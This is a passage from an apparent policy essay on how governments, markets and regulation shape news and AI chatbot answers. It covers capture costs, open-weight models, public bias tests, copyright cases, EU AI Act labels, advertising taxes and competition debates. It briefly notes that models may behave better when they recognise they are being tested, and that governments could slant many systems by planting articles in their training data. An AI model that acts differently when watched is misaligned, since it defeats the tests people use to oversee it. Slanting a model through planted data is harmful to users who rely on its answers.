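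R may also be lower for AI systems. A newspaper can attract readers by putting a scoop on its front page, but few people will switch chatbots because one answered a single question more fully. If an honest answer earned a company only 2, the government could afford to silence fifty systems.

The model also assumes that a single report informs everyone, but an AI system answers one person at a time. Suppose seven systems know about a scandal, one has 60 per cent of users, and the other six share the rest equally. Suppose also that the government would have to pay 15 to silence each one, and that hiding the story from everyone would be worth 100 to it. If they were newspapers, it would have to silence all seven, which would cost 105. Since they are AI systems, it can pay 15 to silence the largest and keep 60 per cent of users from hearing the story from their usual source, which is worth 60.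 It would leave the others alone, because silencing each would be worth less than 7. More rivals would protect the people who use them, but not the leader's users, unless the story spread from one group to the other.

At present it would probably spread, because newspapers and television would report it and few people rely on chatbots alone. The danger grows if more people rely only on chatbots, or if the press loses so many readers to them that it can't afford to investigate.

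A government can also influence AI systems without dealing with their makers. If it publishes enough articles, they may end up in the training data and search results of every system that uses the open web. The government pays for the articles once, however many systems there are, so competition between AI companies gives no protection unless some of them filter the articles out. In a language with few other sources, a government would need far fewer articles to have the same effect.

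### What could expose or undercut a tilt

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot later change a copy on someone else's computer, and the person running it can see and replace its instructions. A government that silenced every large company would still have to deal with everyone who had a copy. But each copy keeps any slant the model picked up in training. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, tilted towards OpenAI by 0.047 in Finke and Casper's test, no less than the company's closed models did. All 15 models that Gorbett and colleagues tested were open-weight, so releasing the weights does not make models' errors independent either.

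Users can move to another chatbot in minutes, and their habits do change quickly. Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they use search engines less, which threatens even companies whose position once seemed secure. An AI company that became known for slanted answers could lose users just as fast. But that threat deters only slants that people hear about, and hardly anyone would discover a tilt of a tenth of a point on their own.

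Public tests are therefore the most promising check, because they can find biases that no single user could. Two researchers compared seven companies by putting the same questions to all their models, and published their code so others could repeat the test. Rival companies can also run such tests, and have a commercial reason to publicise the results. Similarly, in Gentzkow and Kamenica's example of two drug companies, full disclosure became a stable outcome once each could test the other's drug.

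A test can find only what its designers think to look for, and a model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than usual. Finke and Casper's method compares each company's models with those of the other companies, so if all seven companies' models were equally lenient towards the AI industry as a whole, every company would have scored zero.

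## What each view recommends

Each of the four positions traces error to a different cause, so each recommends a different remedy. Public tests, for example, can expose a slanted AI system, but they don't fund reporting, and their results won't bother users who like the slant. A remedy for one cause can also make another worse.

### Paying for reporting

If outlets underproduce accurate information because other people use it without paying, the obvious remedy is to make the users pay. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect information to get worse without certain rules, including intellectual property protection. In their model, paying outlets for each use of a story would lead them to produce more true and false stories in the same proportion, unless AI companies paid only sources they had checked.

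Copyright is an awkward tool for this, because it protects the wording of a story but not the facts in it. An AI system can report in its own words that a water company hid a contamination without infringing the newspaper's copyright. The US Supreme Court went further than copyright in *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), when it stopped one news agency from selling another's fresh reports, even after rewriting them. Louis Brandeis, who joined Holmes's dissent in the Abrams case a year later, dissented, arguing that published knowledge becomes "free as the air to common use". Later courts have narrowed the majority's ruling so much that little of it remains.

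The best-known rulings on AI concern companies copying works to train their models. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, held that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use, which US law allows without permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He suggested that better evidence would often defeat the companies. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. None of these rulings gives a newspaper a claim over facts that an AI system has reworded.

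Legal uncertainty still gives AI companies a reason to buy licences. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year, about 1 per cent of the newspaper's revenue. Smaller outlets have less to sell. An AI company needs to pay only one of the outlets that have a story, so if ten newspapers have the same facts, competition will push the price of those facts towards zero. Licences therefore reward exclusive stories and large archives more than a second newspaper's work checking the same city hall.

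Publishers could bargain together. After Australia passed a law in 2021 that could force large platforms into arbitration with publishers, Google and Meta agreed to pay many publishers. When Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there instead. Publishers can also refuse access to the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI promise to publish which of these programs they use (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Refusal is a weak threat if a publisher loses its place in search results by refusing, and in December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google puts publishers in that position.

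Public funding avoids the bargaining, since a government can pay for an investigation that benefits a whole town. But the government can also withdraw the money. In July 2025, after President Trump had accused public broadcasters of bias, the US Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had promised them, and the corporation that distributed the money closed. In 2019 a committee at the University of Chicago's Stigler Center proposed letting each adult direct $50 of public money to news outlets of their choice. This would make it harder for a government to punish a particular outlet, but people who prefer agreeable news could use their $50 to fund it.

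### Making lies cost more

To reduce the share of false stories, a law has to treat them differently from true ones. In the market where half of readers can spot a lie, a false story costs £40 and earns £50, and the last true story worth producing costs £100 and earns £100. A one in ten chance of a £200 penalty would turn the liar's £10 profit into an expected £10 loss. But if courts mistakenly imposed the same penalty on one true story in a hundred, the expected cost of a true story would rise by £2, and the last one would no longer be worth producing. The true stories most at risk would be those about people who can afford to sue.

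Existing liability law covers few of the falsehoods that matter for public debate. Defamation law protects people's reputations, so nobody can sue over a false claim about inflation. Even a false accusation may not lead to liability. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a claim by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had wrongly linked to embezzlement, partly because the journalist who read the answer had not believed it.

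Content moderation is faster than a court but involves the same trade-off. If moderators removed half of all false stories before anyone read them, a false story would earn £25 on average, well below its cost. If they also removed one true story in ten, the last true story would lose £10. Brazil's courts have faced this trade-off between curbing election disinformation and protecting speech under the constitution, as legal scholar Caio Mario Pereira Neto describes in a summary on ProMarket's *Stigler Center 2025 Antitrust and Competition Conference* (2025).

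Bans are easier to apply when officials do not have to decide what is true. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Its recitals describe the prohibition as a justified interference with freedom of expression. Because the ban depends on consent, it does not show officials how to judge a disputed claim about a tariff.

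### What the EU's labels cover

For disputed claims, EU law mostly relies on disclosure. The AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) explains that companies must design AI systems to tell people when they are talking to an AI, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Whoever publishes a deepfake, or AI-generated text on a matter of public interest, must say that AI made it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start adding the marks. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

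The labels are meant to help readers judge what they see, but they show where a text came from, not whether it is accurate. Suppose one in five AI-written articles is false, one in ten human-written articles is false, and the two kinds are equally common. A reader who sees no labels should put the chance that an article is false at 15 per cent. An AI label raises it to 20 per cent, which is seldom enough to change anyone's mind. The rules also do not require a chatbot to disclose whose interests its instructions serve, though such a disclosure hardly changed what shoppers chose in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

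The exemption from labeling AI-generated text may do more good than the label itself. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, publishers need not label such text if a person has substantively reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. Publishers who dislike the label therefore have a reason to check their text and name someone who will answer for mistakes. But an outlet with no reputation to lose could falsely claim to have reviewed everything.

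### Taxing advertisements and changing feeds

If audiences prefer agreeable falsehoods, spending more on reporting will not make them read it. The usual remedies target businesses that profit from holding people's attention. A 2023 opinion article in the Taipei Times called for regulation to force technology companies away from collecting personal data and selling advertising. Acemoglu and Johnson have proposed a 50 per cent tax on annual digital advertising revenue above $500 million.

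A tax on digital advertising revenue does not change which feed earns the most from advertisements. If a divisive feed brings in £10 a user and a calm one £8, a 50 per cent tax leaves £5 and £4, so the divisive feed still earns more. The tax works only by making another business model more attractive. A platform that could earn £6 a user from subscriptions would switch at 50 per cent, but not at 10 per cent, the top rate of the digital advertising tax that Maryland passed in 2021.

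The effect of switching from advertising to subscriptions depends on who chooses what people read. Subscriptions help in *AI and Social Media*, where a platform chooses what each user sees, but they can make slant worse in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, where readers choose their newspaper. An advertising tax is therefore better suited to social media than to news sites. It would hurt news sites that depend on advertising unless it exempted smaller firms, as Acemoglu and Johnson's does.

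Regulators can also change the feed directly. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The experiment on X suggests that this option will achieve little for people who have used the algorithm for years, since switching it off did not change their opinions. A chronological feed might do more as the default for new users, before the algorithm has influenced whom they follow. But it favours accounts that post often. An account that posts fifty times a day takes up fifty times as much of its followers' feeds as one that posts once, and AI makes it easy to post that often.

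### Acemoglu's proposals of 2026

Anyone who blames unequal influence will want to give other people more power, not just better information. Acemoglu's 2026 book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, adds the college-educated elite to the list of people with too much influence. He argues that this elite grew larger and more powerful as industry declined, and that liberals came to give it too much say. This partly answers Smith's point that professors and columnists are influential too. Acemoglu wants a "working-class liberalism" that, according to MIT Economics' *Retooling to help democracy revive*, has communal roots and avoids social engineering. By working class he means everyone who lives mainly on earnings from work.

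In July 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen pressed Acemoglu on free speech in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). Acemoglu said he would like to be a "free speech absolutist" and also to regulate social media. He would never restrict what Cowen may say, but he would regulate what powerful companies do with it, because their algorithms can find a person's weaknesses and exploit them. He proposes that platforms show only posts from accounts the user has chosen, in chronological order, and accepts that TikTok could not exist under this rule.

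Cowen objected that the printing press had spread Marx and Lenin, with worse results than social media, yet nobody wants to license publishers. Acemoglu answered that societies had learned to live with books by the twentieth century and might in time learn to live with algorithms, in which case he could change his mind. That would make the restriction temporary, but he does not say how anyone would know when to lift it. A better reason to treat feeds differently from books is that a personalised feed can keep a dubious claim away from people who want to rebut it, as it does in Acemoglu's own model of misinformation, whereas everyone can see a book or a front page.

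American courts might not accept the distinction between speech and its distribution. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of which posts to show as expression that the First Amendment protects. But it did not decide whether that protection covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. These are close to the algorithms that worry Acemoglu most.

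Acemoglu judges power by what he calls nondomination, the idea that a community should protect people from those with much more power, and not merely leave them alone. Unions once provided some of that protection, but he thinks a model built on industrial workers no longer fits. Groups that gain power to counteract others can also misuse it. For example, he supports unions in general but told Cowen that teachers' unions no longer serve children's interests.

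### Ownership limits and plural AI

Limits on ownership address unequal influence more directly by stopping one person from controlling many outlets. Maciej Bernatt and Marta Sznajder explain on ProMarket's *Stigler Center 2025 Antitrust and Competition Conference* (2025) that Europe treats media pluralism as a democratic value, so regulators there consider more than a merger's effect on prices. The European Media Freedom Act requires national authorities to assess how media mergers would affect pluralism and editorial independence.

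Dividing ownership can worsen underproduction. Four newspapers with £40,000 each cannot afford a £50,000 investigation, but one newspaper with £160,000 can. And officials who decide which mergers protect pluralism can favour owners who treat them kindly.

For AI, the equivalent is to have many systems, some of them public. Acemoglu worries that large language models concentrate power, and prefers specialised models trained on high-quality data in particular fields. Cowen replied that the market is almost bound to be competitive, because companies can already use open models only months behind the best. Acemoglu estimated a chance of about 30 per cent that power will not end up with the leading model companies, but said he was making the number up.

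In 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open, public AI model. A public system could help if private companies all slanted their answers the same way. It would probably share many of their systems' errors, though, and it would be the easiest system for governments to capture unless its governance protected it.

### Economists disagree about competition

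In April 2025 the Stigler Center held a conference on whether economic concentration harms the marketplace of ideas. The center's *2025 Antitrust and Competition Conference* (2025) introduces the theme with a 1957 remark that "he who pays the piper will call the tune". Panels covered media ownership, AI, academic research and think tanks, and participants disagreed about both the harm and the remedy.

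Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, argues in *Transcript FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson Keynote* (2025) that enforcing competition law would protect free speech. He says a few dominant platforms can censor users without losing them, whether on their own initiative, by agreement or under pressure from officials. His point about officials resembles Besley and Prat's argument about capture.

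In a later interview with Ferguson, published by ProMarket (2025), the law professor Eric Posner doubted that most people go to social media for an open exchange of ideas. He added that if they did, they would want everyone on one platform, which favours monopoly. Asked about his suspicion that platforms had colluded to remove Donald Trump, Ferguson agreed that he had no evidence but said the possibility justified looking into it. He also said that competition may be weak if a platform drives away many users and suffers no loss. But a platform might also thrive after tightening its rules because most users liked the change.

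Two other economists, Edlin and Shapiro (2025), replied in *The FTC Is Threatening Free Speech* that his remedy might not work and that he himself was the threat. (Carl Shapiro is not the Shapiro who wrote with Gentzkow.) Edlin and Shapiro argue that platforms competing for attention may produce more outrage, just as competing factories produce more goods. They think each company had its own reasons to act after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, so the companies' similar decisions are not evidence of collusion. In their view, the FTC may act against collusion or deception, but not against a policy that one platform chooses for itself, even if that platform is a monopoly. Both disclosed past work for Google, and Shapiro had also advised Apple.

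Alissa Cooper and Zander Arnao took nearly the opposite view in the same ProMarket series, blaming weak competition for the way dominant platforms design their algorithms. Andrey Mir, a speaker on the policy panel, warned in *The Benefits of Platform Monopoly* (2025) that people who want to break up platforms overlook the benefits of monopoly.

Interoperability, which means making rival services work together, might preserve some of those benefits. If users could take their contacts to another platform, as people keep their telephone number when they change phone company, the new platform would not have to start empty. *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware* (Singh, 2025) proposes a related change, in which independent companies would offer competing algorithms for the same platform and users would choose one. Singh writes on ProMarket that this market could also become concentrated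 unless the law guaranteed access to the platform and kept the platform's own business separate. Georgetown's Massive Data Institute suggests starting on open networks such as Mastodon and Bluesky, which do not need to be forced to cooperate.

These proposals reduce an owner's control over what people see, but they don't reduce people's taste for agreeable news. Someone who can choose an algorithm can choose one that never contradicts them. Better competition between feeds also doesn't fund reporting.

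### When the regulator is the interest to fear

Ferguson himself described how officials can control speech without passing a law. They can tell a company, "We can make your life difficult", and investigate it until giving in is cheaper than resisting. The FTC's treatment of Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, is an example. In 2023 the group reported that X had placed companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. Reason (2026) recounts that Texas and Missouri opened investigations of the group, federal courts blocked those investigations on First Amendment grounds, and the FTC then began its own.

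*Censorship-by-Proxy*, a white paper by the International Center for Law & Economics, finds that the government has pressured private companies over speech under both parties. It considers credible the accusation that the Biden administration pressed platforms to suppress claims about the 2020 election and health. Under President Trump, it reports, the FTC warned Apple about its choice of news stories and attached speech-related conditions to a merger, and the FCC chair made threats over the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. It recommends reducing the agencies' discretion, so that whoever controls them has less power. This follows from Coase's doubt that officials are any more disinterested when they regulate ideas than when they regulate goods.

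Restraint protects speakers from the state but leaves private advantages as they are. ICLE relies on competing private judgements to bring out the truth, and the other three positions dispute that this works. Restraint also needs someone to enforce it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people whose posts platforms had removed could not sue over official pressure unless they could link that pressure to a likely future restriction. ICLE concludes that platforms may be the only ones who can sue, but a platform that has chosen to comply has little reason to.

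The US government has also tried to make AI systems politically neutral. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Companies can meet the neutrality rule partly by disclosing a model's instructions and test results. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts.

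The order addresses supply-side distortion, and its disclosure rule could help if agencies published what they learned. The order does not bind the versions that companies sell to the public, which it says the government should be hesitant to regulate. But a company may find it cheaper to train one model for everyone, and the government's idea of neutrality would then reach ordinary users too. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, so it is not neutral about what counts as bias. Unlike the bribes in the capture model, this pressure costs the government little, because it was going to buy the software anyway.
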